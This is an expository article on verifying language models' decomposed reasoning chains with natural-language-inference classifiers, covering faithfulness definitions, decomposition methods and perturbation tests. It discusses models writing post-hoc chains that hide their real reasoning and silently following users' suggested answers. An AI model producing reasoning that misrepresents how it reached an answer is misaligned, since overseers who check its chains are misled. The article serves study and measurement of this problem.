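# Checking decomposed reasoning chains with natural-language-inference models

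## What a reasoning chain is and what checking it can mean

A reasoning chain is the sequence of steps that a language model writes before its final answer to a question. Models often answer hard questions better when they write such steps. Because the steps are ordinary sentences, a person or another program can also check them one at a time. The program can be a classifier for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text supports another. Checking is easier if the model first splits the question into simpler sub-questions and answers those, since each answer is then a short claim that makes sense on its own. What passing a check shows depends on the meaning of "faithful", which can be either that a source supports the steps or that the model relied on them to reach its answer. A chain can be faithful in either sense without being faithful in the other.

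### Chains and sub-questions

The usual free-form reasoning chain is a chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to write one by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. In one of their illustrations, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The chain works out 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, before giving the answer. Reasoning models, which became common from late 2024, write a chain without examples to copy, and Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes them as models that show their working. Wei and colleagues were more cautious. They said a chain suggests how the model might have reached its answer, but left open what computation actually supports that answer.

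Checking a chain step by step requires knowing where each step begins and ends. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, write a chain as $r = s_1, \dots, s_n$, where each step $s_i$ is a self-contained sentence that the model generates from the steps before it, and $s_n$ contains the answer. Real chains seldom fit this definition. One can split them at sentence ends or blank lines, but the size of the pieces then depends on the format of the model's training data, as Lee and Hockenmaier point out in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025).

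Decomposition fixes the boundaries between steps in advance. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?" The model writes two sub-questions asking when each band formed. It answers 1996 for The Shins and 2004 for Paramore, then gives yes as its final answer. Both dates and the final answer are correct. Each step of the chain pairs a sub-question $q_i$ with its sub-answer $a_i$.

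The model can produce these pairs in two ways. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes all the sub-questions and sub-answers in one continuous generation, with the original question in its context. In factored decomposition, it answers each sub-question in a separate prompt that omits the original question, so the prompt about Paramore does not mention The Shins or any comparison. Afterwards, the model uses the collected pairs to answer the original question, a stage Radhakrishnan and colleagues call recomposition.

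The example chain goes from the second sub-answer to "yes" without comparing 1996 with 2004. A human reader makes the comparison without noticing, but an automatic checker can't check it until someone writes it down.

### Natural language inference

An NLI problem consists of two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral toward it. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) built a training set for this task by showing people the caption of a photo and asking them to write three new captions. If the original caption describes two dogs running through a field, "There are animals outdoors" is definitely true (entailment), a caption about puppies chasing a stick might be true (neutral), and a caption about the pets sitting on a couch is definitely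 false (contradiction).

The premise "The Shins formed in Albuquerque, New Mexico, in 1996" entails "The Shins formed in 1996" and contradicts "The Shins formed in 1992". It is neutral toward "The Shins formed before Paramore" because it doesn't mention Paramore, even though that sentence is true. Neutral therefore means only that this premise does not establish whether the hypothesis is true or false. Entailment also runs in one direction, so "The Shins formed in 1996" does not entail anything about Albuquerque. The standard is looser than logical proof, since a premise counts as entailing a hypothesis if a typical reader of the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is most likely true.

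Bowman and colleagues also describe a problem that is important for reasoning chains. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. The sub-answer "It formed in 1996" has the same problem, because a classifier that receives only this sentence and a source cannot determine which band "it" refers to. Someone has to replace "it" with the band's name before the check.

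An entailment classifier is a model trained on NLI data that takes a premise and a hypothesis and outputs the probability that the premise supports the hypothesis. Lee and Hockenmaier describe two ways to use it on reasoning chains, both with a step as the hypothesis. The classifier can check a fact by using the source text as the premise, or check an inference by using the earlier steps as the premise.

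### Four properties under one word

Work on reasoning chains uses "faithful" in two senses, both inherited from earlier research. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) called a machine-written summary of a news article faithful if the article supported everything in it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) called an explanation of a model's decision faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the decision. They distinguished this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a benchmark of human-labelled reasoning steps, calls the first sense context faithfulness and the second process faithfulness. Shen, Wang and colleagues complain in *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) that evaluations often also confuse faithfulness with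 correctness.

So there are four properties to keep apart:

- The final answer is correct. "Yes" is correct for the band question, whatever the model wrote on the way.
- A step is true. The Shins did form in 1996.
- A step has context faithfulness: the source text given to the model supports it, or it follows validly from what that text supports.
- A step has process faithfulness: it reflects what actually led the model to its answer.

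Small changes to the band example make them differ. In the table, the source contains both correct dates unless the first column describes something else, and a chain counts as true only if both its dates are correct.

| What happens (invented cases) | Answer correct | Sub-answers true | Source supports them | They led to the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model writes 1992 for The Shins, compares it with 2004 and answers yes | yes | no | no | yes |
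| The source covers only The Shins; the model supplies 2004 from memory, compares and answers yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A misprint in the source gives 2006 for The Shins; the model copies it, compares and answers no | no | no | yes | yes |
| The model writes 1996 and 2004 but would have answered yes whatever the dates | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The user suggests that the answer is no; the model writes 1996 and 2004, then follows the suggestion | no | yes | yes | no |

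The year 1992 in the first case is an easy mistake to make, because James Mercer started The Shins as a side project to another band, Flake Music, which had been active since 1992. The error doesn't change the answer, since 1992 also comes before 2004, so anyone who checked only the answer would miss it.

The second case is what Maynez and colleagues call a factual hallucination, a true statement that the source does not contain. In their example, a summary dates a London mayoral election to 2016, though the article never mentions the year. They were inclined to accept such additions when they improved the summary, but noted that the field had no consensus. Context faithfulness, as Pham and colleagues define it, does not allow them, so 2004 fails. This is strict, but a checker that has only the source can't tell whether the model remembered a fact or guessed it correctly.

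A misprint in the source produces the opposite mismatch, where a claim is supported but false. An entailment classifier compares two texts and cannot check the band's actual history, so it should accept the misprinted year, 2006. How likely a supported claim is to be true therefore depends on which source is chosen.

The fourth case is difficult because its text is identical to that of the sound chain. Shen and colleagues call steps that a model constructs to justify an answer already fixed post-hoc reasoning. They define the detection problem as a function $f(q, \mathcal{C})$ that takes a question and a chain and returns 1 if the chain misrepresents the model's internal reasoning $\mathcal{R}$ and 0 if it does not. But nobody can observe $\mathcal{R}$. Two runs of the band question could have the same $q$ and $\mathcal{C}$ even if the chain matches the model's internal reasoning in only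 one of them, and any function of $q$ and $\mathcal{C}$ would then be wrong about one of the runs.

One response is to look for visible signs of unfaithfulness. Shen and colleagues had two experts label chains as faithful or unfaithful from signs in the text, such as a skipped step. Jacovi and Goldberg had argued years earlier that people should not judge faithfulness at all, since a person who reads an explanation can only assess how plausible it is. They are surely right about the fourth case, where the text contains no such sign, but expert labels may still catch chains that do contain one. Lee and Hockenmaier class the process sense of faithfulness under coherence, on the ground that an answer is unfaithful if the previous steps do not support it. This comes close to defining the difficulty away, because the band chain in the fourth case is perfectly coherent even though the dates had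 no effect on the answer.

The other response is to intervene. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) sets two definitions side by side for a chain with three parts: a problem $e_1$, a middle step $e_2$ and a solution $e_3$. The first definition compares the model's chain with the correct one, and under it the fourth case passes. The second requires that the model's last move depend on the middle step alone:

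$$\hat{f}_2(e_1, e_2) = f_2(e_2) \quad \text{for every } e_1 \text{ and } e_2,$$

where $f_2$ is the correct rule for getting from the middle step to the solution and $\hat{f}_2$ is what the model does. (Full faithfulness also requires the model to get from the problem to the correct middle step.) For the bands, $f_2$ is the comparison of two years. If someone replaces 1996 with 2010, the model has to answer no, even though the question still names The Shins and the model may well have the real date stored somewhere.

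This second definition is demanding and requires slightly more than process faithfulness. A model that always compared years the wrong way round would fail it, even though the model was using its steps. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) separates faithfulness from validity. A chain is faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on, and valid if its steps are correct and fit together.

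Process faithfulness probably also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg argued for a graded notion because any readable explanation is an approximation. A model might rely partly on the two dates and partly on a vague association of The Shins with the 1990s. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that even a match between a chain and selected signals inside the model may capture only part of the computation.

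### The procedure in order

Checking a decomposed chain takes six stages. They bear on different properties, and none of them compares the final answer with an answer key.

1. Write the sub-questions. The model turns the band question into two questions about founding dates. This stage establishes none of the four properties, but it determines what the later stages can examine. If the model had asked only "Which band is older?", there would be no dates to look up.

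2. Answer the sub-questions, in one generation or in separate prompts. The choice bears on process faithfulness. Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected separate prompts to help because a hint in the original question, such as a user's suggested answer, cannot shape a sub-answer written without sight of it, provided the sub-question does not carry the hint along. During recomposition the model sees the original question again, and the hint with it.

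3. Test whether the final answer depends on the sub-answers. This is a perturbation test: change or remove part of the chain, ask for the final answer again and see whether it changes. It bears on process faithfulness and on nothing else. The change has to be one that matters. Replacing 1996 with 1997 leaves "yes" correct, so an unchanged answer would be uninformative, whereas replacing it with 2010 ought to turn the answer to "no".

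4. Check each sub-answer against a source. The source passage is the premise and the sub-answer, written out as a full sentence with the band's name in it, is the hypothesis. Jacovi and colleagues call a step of this kind an attribution step, one that states a fact to be checked against something external. The check bears on context faithfulness, and on truth only as far as the source is reliable.

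5. Check the inferences. A logical step is one that the model infers from earlier steps. Here the premise is the pair of sub-answers and the hypothesis is "The Shins formed before Paramore", the sentence that the original chain left out. The check covers the second half of context faithfulness, valid deduction, and it takes the facts as given. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with a chain that cites a wrong population for Texas, finds it larger than the figure for California and concludes that Texas has more people. The conclusion is false and the inference is fine.

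6. Combine the verdicts. An aggregation rule turns the judgments on single steps into one judgment on the chain. Jacovi and colleagues use a strict rule under which a chain is correct only if every step is, though irrelevant steps do not count against it. For the bands this means that both dates and the comparison must pass. If they do, and the source is accurate, "yes" has to be correct. The perturbation result needs a separate line in the record, because a high score for source support cannot make up for dates that had no effect on the answer.

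## Writing the sub-questions

If a sub-question is vague or assumes something false, even a very good classifier is little help in checking the sub-answer. Many of the decomposition failures that researchers have reported are caused by wording.

### Factored and chain-of-thought decomposition

Radhakrishnan and colleagues teach the model to decompose with worked examples. One of these asks for the maiden name of the wife of the NBA's all-time leading scorer and offers four names to choose from. Factored decomposition deals with it like this:

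1. The model reads the question and the choices and writes a first list of sub-questions: "Which NBA player has the all-time scoring record?", "Who is the wife of *answer 1*?" and "What is the maiden name of *answer 2*?" The words in italics are placeholders for sub-answers that the model doesn't have yet.
2. A program picks out the sub-questions without placeholders and puts each into a prompt of its own. Here that is only the one about the scoring record, and the model answers LeBron James.
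3. The model gets this sub-answer back and updates the list. It can copy, delete or edit the remaining sub-questions, and here it writes "Who is the wife of LeBron James?"
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat. The next two rounds give Savannah James and then Brinson.
5. When the model has what it needs, it writes a fixed end marker, and the program collects the answered pairs, $x = [(q_1, a_1), (q_2, a_2), (q_3, a_3)]$.
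6. In recomposition, the model sees the original question, the choices and $x$, and chooses Brinson.

The number of rounds depends on how many sub-questions have to wait for others. In another worked example, the model has to find the sum of the largest prime and the largest odd number between 1 and 10. This takes five sub-questions but only three rounds, because the model can list the primes and the odd numbers in the same round.

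Radhakrishnan and colleagues use a separate prompt for each stage. The decomposition prompt tells the model that somebody else will answer each sub-question without seeing the original problem, so it should never write "the teacher" without explaining which teacher. The answering prompt allows the reply "Unknown" and gives "What is the dog's name?" as an example of a question that might need it. The recomposition prompt describes the sub-answers as carefully selected for accuracy and tells the model to defer to them, although nobody has checked them. That makes sense if the aim is a final answer that follows from the chain. But when a model accepts a deliberately corrupted sub-answer, it may partly be following this instruction.

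Chain-of-thought decomposition is simpler. The model answers each sub-question right after writing it and continues until the end marker. A final prompt then asks for the most likely choice. The sub-questions don't need placeholders because the model has already written LeBron James's name by the time it asks about his wife.

Neither algorithm guarantees a useful split. For "Was Michael Jackson born in the United States?", a sub-question in the worked example of chain-of-thought decomposition is where he was born, and the answer is Gary, Indiana. The worked example of factored decomposition has only one sub-question, which repeats the original. Answering it in a separate prompt can still hide a hint from the model, but the chain has no step to check except the answer itself.

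### Questions written after a draft answer

A model can also answer first and write its questions afterwards. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model draft an answer, write questions that test the draft's facts, answer those questions, and then revise the draft. In their example, someone asks for politicians born in New York, and the draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. The model then asks where each was born, answers Chicago, Queens and Boston, and keeps only Trump of the three.

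Dhuliawala and colleagues compared several ways to answer the verification questions. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers in one generation, with the draft in its context. The two-step version answers all the questions together in a new prompt that leaves out the draft. The factored version, a name taken from Radhakrishnan and colleagues, gives each question its own prompt. For biographies, they also tried following the factored version with an extra prompt that compares each answer with the draft. All the results below are for Llama 65B, an open model from 2023.

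| Version | Wikidata lists (precision) | Wikipedia category lists (precision) | Short factual questions (F1) | Biographies (FActScore) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft only | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | not tested | not tested |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 63.7 |
| Factored with comparison | not tested | not tested | not tested | 71.4 |

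Precision is the share of listed names that are correct, F1 combines precision with the share of correct answers found, and FActScore is the percentage of facts in a biography that an automatic fact-checker finds supported. The factored version beats the joint one on all four tasks, though only slightly on the short questions. On the lists, the two-step version does about as well as the factored one, so most of the benefit there seems to come from hiding the draft rather than from hiding the questions from each other. Each list task has fewer than 60 questions, so small differences are weak evidence. For biographies, the explicit comparison adds 7.7 points, while separate prompts add 2.9.

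Revision also removes some correct content. On the Wikidata lists, the two-step version cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

Short questions help because models often answer them correctly even when they get the same facts wrong in a longer answer. Only about 17% of the names in the Wikidata drafts were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the questions about individual names correctly.

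A verification question has to ask about the same fact as the draft. To illustrate the comparison step, Dhuliawala and colleagues imagine a draft that mentions the 1845 US annexation of Texas and a verification question that asks when Texas seceded from Mexico. The answer is 1836, which they treat as an inconsistency. Both dates are right, since secession and annexation were different events, so revising the draft to match the answer would make it worse.

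The model writes verification questions after its draft, so they can help check whether the draft is true but can't show how the model reached it. Only the revised answer could depend on them.

### Questions that stand alone

In factored decomposition, each sub-question must make sense without the original question. Kang and Li (2026), whose *DeFT-RAG* system answers questions from retrieved documents, call a sub-question self-contained when it names everything it asks about and does not depend on the answer to another sub-question. For example, if an earlier sub-question asked which sea the Rhine flows into, "Where does the North Sea meet the Atlantic?" is self-contained, but "Where does that sea meet the Atlantic?" makes no sense without the earlier answer.

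One test of whether a sub-question is self-contained is whether it would mean the same thing as part of a different question. Kang and Li's system stores the answers to sub-questions so that it can reuse them. Once it has found where the Sazerac Company has its headquarters, for example, it can use that answer for questions about either of two whiskeys the company makes. Across 1,000 questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions need several facts in sequence, 23.1% of the sub-answers came from the store. Accuracy was 64.2% with the store and 62.9% without it, but the difference was not significant. Self-contained sub-questions also help the entailment check, because they supply the names that short sub-answers leave out.

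A sub-question that depends on an earlier answer should refer to it explicitly. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write each decomposition as a small program. To find which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital, the program's steps are to list the founding members, find the capital city of *answer 1*, and then find the northernmost city in *answer 2*. Each line also specifies the type of answer, such as a list or a single piece of text. This format makes missing steps easier to spot. The printed example is one step short, because it ends with a city although the answer should be a country.

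Placeholders can refer to the wrong answer. In the prime-number example from Radhakrishnan and colleagues' published prompt, sub-question 2 asks for the largest number in *answer 2*, its own answer, instead of *answer 1*. When the model writes the list in advance, it also has to anticipate facts it hasn't found yet. Kang and Li give two cases from an earlier system, LogicRAG. Asked who owns the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme, it planned to look up the composer's label, and so named the wrong owner. Asked about the city where the performer of the album *Darlings* formed his band, it searched for the city of "the performer" before finding out who that was.

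Their own system writes only one sub-question at a time:

$$q_{t+1} = \text{LLM}(Q, F_t), \qquad F_{t+1} = F_t \cup \{(q_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\},$$

where $Q$ is the original question and $F_t$ is the table of answered pairs after $t$ steps. Since the table already contains the names that the next sub-question needs, there is nothing to plan or substitute. With GPT-4o mini, the system got 62.9% of MuSiQue questions right, against 57.7% for the best of 13 other methods. It also uses a separately trained model to filter the retrieved passages, so the wording of the sub-questions may account for only part of that gain.

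One advantage of placeholders for checking is that they record which earlier sub-answer a step relies on. A checker needs this information to choose the premise for a logical step. If the sub-questions contain only names, someone has to reconstruct those links.

### Hidden assumptions

A sub-question can stand alone and still assume something false. *If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025) uses the example claim "A Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928". A model that splits this claim into questions might ask "Which Bollywood movie has won the Oscar in 1928?" This question presupposes that there was an Oscar in 1928 and that a Bollywood film won it, but the first Oscars were in 1929. A model that accepts the question may name a film, and the checker then investigates that film and misses the false presupposition.

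Roy Dipta and Ferraro add a second prompt that rewrites each question without its presuppositions. This one becomes, in essence, three questions:

- Was there an Oscar in 1928?
- If so, did a Bollywood film win it?
- If one did, what was the film?

The answer to the first sub-question is no, so the others no longer matter. Even this wording is slightly ambiguous, because the 1929 ceremony honoured films from 1927 and 1928, and someone might call one of those awards an Oscar "in 1928". It would be safer to ask about a ceremony held in 1928.

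They report that the whole method improves claim verification by 2–5%, but most of this gain comes from asking sub-questions rather than from removing their presuppositions. Across 18 combinations of dataset, prompt and model, ordinary sub-questions raised balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on supported and unsupported claims) by about 2.3 points on average, and removing presuppositions added about 0.7. Removing presuppositions raised the score by 0 to 3.5 points on biomedical claims but lowered it in four of six settings on claims from Wikipedia, which doesn't fit the paper's statement that it helps consistently.

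In the case with the largest gain, accuracy on unsupported claims rose from 57.0% to 64.7%, while accuracy on supported claims hardly changed. This pattern would be expected if hidden assumptions in the questions had been letting false claims through. However, Roy Dipta and Ferraro did not check by hand whether the rewritten questions were free of presuppositions.

Rewriting questions in this way tends to produce yes/no questions, and Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with the facts in such questions whether they were right or wrong. On the Wikipedia category lists, their factored version reached a precision of 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. For the Bollywood claim, "In what year did the first Oscar ceremony take place?" would probably be better than either kind of question above. It doesn't suggest 1928 to the model, and the answer,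 1929, exposes the false assumption.

Written sub-answers can be checked, but producing them may lower accuracy. Roy Dipta and Ferraro's method normally gives the verifying model only the questions. When they had a model write out the answers first, accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, by up to 3.2 points. They suspect that mistakes in the sub-answers carried over into the verdict.

### Literal and implied sub-questions

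A set of sub-questions can leave out something important even when each question is fine. Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, studied this with political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Annotators read the fact-checkers' explanation of each verdict and wrote the yes/no questions that it answered. The questions had to be clear and relevant, and the set had to cover the claim without repeating itself. The questions did not have to stand alone, since readers had the claim in front of them, but factored decomposition does require questions that stand alone.

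They then sorted a sample of the questions into two kinds. Literal questions follow from the wording of the claim, while implied questions need knowledge from outside it. For example, one Facebook post claimed that Nancy Pelosi bought $1.25 million of Tesla shares a day before Joe Biden ordered the whole federal fleet to go electric. A literal question is whether Biden's order really requires an all-electric fleet. An implied question is whether the purchase was insider trading, which the post plainly implies but never mentions.

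Chen and colleagues trained a language model, T5-3B, to write the questions from the claim alone. It recovered 74% of the literal questions but only 18% of the implied ones. When they also gave it the fact-checkers' explanation, these figures rose to 95% and 50%.

Implied questions are harder partly because the model can't build them from the claim's words alone. About 56% of the words in a literal question also appear in the claim, compared with 28% for an implied one. Of the implied questions, 39% required domain knowledge, 38% required the background to the claim, 17% depended on what the speaker meant to suggest, and 7% required care with statistics, such as noticing that the country with the most gun deaths need not have the highest rate. The model also often needs evidence to think of the very question it would use to search for that evidence.

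In *Learning to Decompose*, Zhou, Richardson and colleagues (2022) suggest another reason: writers leave obvious connections unstated. Answering "Is Albany, GA more crowded than Albany, NY?" requires the population and area of each city. But a text that describes a city as crowded seldom explains that this means many people in a small space, so models see few examples of the link. Zhou and colleagues tried to fill this gap by training a model on 2.6 million pairs of related sentences from different news reports of the same event.

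Even a complete set of sub-questions helps little if the sub-answers are wrong. Zhou and colleagues also tested T5-3B on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need unstated steps. The model scored 53.3% with the question alone, 59.7% with the right sub-questions added, and 84.5% when it also had the facts that answer them. A larger model can supply more of these facts itself, but it still has to get them right.

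A missing comparison is easy to add as a sub-question. StrategyQA includes a question about whether the Swiss Guard could fill the chairs of the Virginia General Assembly. Its decomposition consists of sub-questions about the size of the Guard (135 men), the number of seats (140), and whether the first number is at least as large as the second. The band example from the previous section lacked this last step. If the model also has to answer "Is 1996 earlier than 2004?", the comparison becomes part of the chain.

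Newer models probably miss fewer implied questions than T5-3B did, but the recent coverage figures measure something easier. Roy Dipta and Ferraro found that their questions covered about 89% of the parts of a claim, but those parts came from the claim's own text, and the model was given the evidence before it wrote the questions. Madhwal and colleagues inspected 120 decompositions by Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, and judged 103 valid. The other 17, about one in seven, would misdirect every later check.

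Adding extra questions to be safe can also reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues estimated each claim's rating on PolitiFact's six-level scale from the share of its sub-questions answered yes. When one of the researchers removed the unrelated questions, an average of only 0.3 per claim, the typical error fell from 1.05 levels to 0.73.

### Failures in the output

One of three recurring problems that Radhakrishnan and colleagues found in factored decompositions is that the model sometimes writes a sub-question nobody could answer without more context. The result is often the reply "Unknown" or a leftover placeholder where a name should be, and a program can search for both. A plausible answer about the wrong thing is harder to catch. If the sub-question is "When did the band form?", the model may pick a band. Writing the name into the sub-question before asking it fixes this. The researchers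 also added worked examples to their prompt to prevent such sub-questions, but the model still wrote some.

Badly worded sub-questions can even make a model's reasoning look more faithful. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested how often a model agreed with users who mentioned their own views before asking a question. The model agreed less often when it used factored decomposition. They think this was probably because the sub-questions left out the information about the user, and they don't count the result as clear evidence of greater faithfulness.

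The model also repeats unanswered sub-questions without fixing what was wrong with them, so the same sub-question appears two or more times in the output, each time with "Unknown". Kang and Li's system records unanswered sub-questions and shows them to the model so that it tries something else. It also compares each new sub-question with the old ones, ignoring small differences in form, and asks for another if it finds a match, though it can miss paraphrases. After six steps, the system stops asking sub-questions and answers the original question directly from retrieved passages. That may be the best way to get an answer, but anyone who wants to check the reasoning should mark such cases, because the final answer no longer comes from the sub-answers.

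Sometimes the sub-answers support more than one of the choices. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' samples include the question "When should you watch out for vampires?" The choices are at night, in dark places, during the full moon, or not at all, because vampires aren't real. One sub-question was whether vampires exist according to folklore, and the model's answer was no. Its next sub-answers were that vampires are active at night and that the phase of the moon affects them. The last sub-question combined these, and its answer was to watch out during a new moon. The model's final answer was dark places, which appears in none of the sub-answers.

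The problem starts with the first sub-question, which confuses folklore with reality. Vampires exist in folklore, so "no" answers a different question from the model's. "Do vampires exist in reality?" would have separated the first choice from the other three. Radhakrishnan and colleagues would like the model to discuss openly which of several supported answers is correct. A checker can also look for the problem by testing every choice, including those the model rejected, against the sub-answers. If two choices pass, or the chosen one fails, the chain needs another sub-question before its final answer can be trusted much.

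## Testing whether the final answer depends on the sub-answers

A chain can have well-worded sub-questions and correct sub-answers without affecting the final answer. A perturbation test can show whether the chain affects the answer, and decomposition makes this easier to test because each sub-answer is a separate item. In the band chain, the tester can delete "Paramore was formed in 2004", replace 2004 with 1990, or leave the sentence alone and edit the passage the date came from. In a free-form chain of thought, the same date may appear in several sentences and the conclusion, so the model can easily recover from a change to one of them.

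### Four tests

The truncation test shows the model only part of its own chain. Given a chain $x = [x_1, \dots, x_n]$, the tester asks for a final answer after no steps at all, after $x_1$, after $x_1$ and $x_2$, and so on, without letting the model write anything in between. Radhakrishnan and colleagues plot how often the answer already matches the one from the full chain. If $p(t)$ is this percentage when the model has seen a fraction $t$ of the chain, their score is the area above the curve,

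$$S = \int_0^1 \bigl(100 - p(t)\bigr)\,dt,$$

which they approximate with trapezoids. A model that gives the same answer from the start scores 0. The top of the scale is less obvious. Suppose a model guesses yes or no at random until it has both band dates. Half of its guesses match the eventual answer, so $p$ is 50, 50 and 100 at the three points, and $S$ is only 37.5. Scores on yes/no questions therefore look low even if the model needs the whole chain.

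To insert a mistake, the tester asks the model in a separate prompt to rewrite one step $x_i$ so that it contains an error. The model then regenerates the later steps from the altered one and answers the original question using the new chain. Without this regeneration, the chain may contradict itself. For example, if the tester changes the holder of the NBA scoring record but the next sub-question is still about LeBron James's wife, the model can easily recover the original answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a 2026 paper on when chains matter, distinguishes truncation, which tests whether the model needs its chain, from inserting an error, which tests whether a wrong chain constrains what comes next.

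Regeneration also means the model can recover from the inserted mistake. In one example from Radhakrishnan and colleagues, the question is how to describe the fact that a shoe changes form at a certain heat level, and the right choice is its melting range. The inserted mistake was a sub-answer that rejected this choice. The model then added a sub-question that wasn't in the original chain, answered it with "The melting range, or none of these", and kept its final answer.

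In the hint test, the tester adds something to the prompt that should not affect the answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used two hints. In one, the user suggests a wrong choice but asks for the model's own view. In the other, the correct choice in every worked example is A. A drop in accuracy suggests the chain is unfaithful only if the chain doesn't mention the hint. A model that writes "the user thinks it's no, so I'll say no" is reasoning badly but faithfully. None of the chains the researchers read mentioned either hint. In their separate test with users who described their own views, the model did openly reason about the user, which is another reason they didn't treat that result as evidence about faithfulness.

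The last test changes the source and leaves the chain to the model. For example, someone edits the passage about The Shins so that it gives 2010 instead of 1996, then runs the whole procedure again. The sub-answer and the final answer can each change or stay the same:

| New sub-answer for The Shins | New final answer | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | no | The edit reached the final answer through the sub-answer |
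| 2010 | yes | The model copied the date but didn't use it |
| 1996 | yes | The model relied on memory instead of the passage |
| 1996 | no | The passage affected the answer by a route that the chain doesn't show |

The tester can also withhold the passage, but a shorter prompt may itself affect the model. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* by removing an irrelevant passage from the comparison version, so that both versions had the same number of passages.

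### The comparison from 2023

Radhakrishnan and colleagues applied the first three tests to chain of thought and to both kinds of decomposition. They used a single model, which Anthropic had fine-tuned with human feedback from the same base model as Claude 1.3. It answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four datasets: HotpotQA (yes/no questions only), StrategyQA, OpenBookQA (elementary science), and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Every method used worked examples based on the same 14 questions. The model generated five samples for each output, and a separate preference model chose the best.

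| Measure | No chain | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score $S$ | n/a | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a mistake | n/a | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy change when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | −16.6 | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Accuracy change when every example has answer A (points) | −7.1 | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

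The largest difference is in the mistake test, where the model changed its answer about three times as often with either kind of decomposition as with chain of thought. The three methods ranked in the same order on every dataset, though the differences were smallest on OpenBookQA. In the truncation test, factored decomposition needed much more of its chain than the other two methods, while chain-of-thought decomposition scored about the same as plain chain of thought. All three methods were fairly close on TruthfulQA.

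Not every inserted mistake ought to change the answer. From reading samples, the researchers estimated that over two-thirds of the corrupted chains contained errors that almost certainly should. They concluded that their percentages understate how sensitive the model is, because the remaining mistakes may not have called for a change. But the same estimate also implies a good deal of ignored reasoning. If two-thirds of the corrupted factored chains should have changed the answer and only 33.6% did, then at least a third of them contained a serious error that had no effect. For chain of thought, the same subtraction gives at least 57%. (This assumes that mistakes were equally serious for all three methods.)

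The hint results are less favourable to decomposition in general. When the user suggested a wrong answer, chain-of-thought decomposition lost 29.1 points, more than plain chain of thought or the model without any chain. Factored decomposition lost 9.2 points, probably while writing the sub-questions and during recomposition, the two stages where the model could see the hint. The hint about answer A had little effect on any method that used a chain. The researchers attributed the 2.1-point gain to noise, and the test excluded half of the HotpotQA and StrategyQA questions because their correct answer was A.

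Whether chain-of-thought decomposition is more faithful than plain chain of thought therefore depends on how the tests are combined. Radhakrishnan and colleagues averaged the two hint results, rescaled the hint, truncation and mistake measures to a 0-to-1 scale, and weighted them equally. Suppose the rescaling gives 0 to the worst of the three methods on each measure and 1 to the best. Then chain of thought scores 0.13 overall, chain-of-thought decomposition 0.30 and factored decomposition 1. If the hint measure gets more than about 54% of the weight and the other two split the rest evenly, plain chain of thought scores higher than chain-of-thought decomposition. When readers asked about the paper online, the Anthropic researchers acknowledged that a different weighting could reverse this ranking and said they had no very compelling theory of why chain-of-thought decomposition helps.

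Factored decomposition did best on every faithfulness measure, so it ranks first however the measures are weighted. It was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought. On OpenBookQA it got 85.7% right, compared with 88.0% when the model was given worked examples and no reasoning chain. The researchers had very little confidence that the loss of accuracy relative to chain of thought would generalise.

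### What a changed answer shows

If inserting a mistake into a sub-answer changes the final answer, the model may have been relying on that sub-answer. But the final answer would also change in a pipeline that has no other way to produce one, or with a model that changes its answers easily.

A small program could handle the last stage of the band question by comparing two years and printing yes or no. Its output would depend entirely on the sub-answers, so it would pass every mistake test. That dependence is useful, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at the dates. If a user's hint had led the model to write 2010 for The Shins, the program would print the answer the user wanted, and the chain would still look sound.

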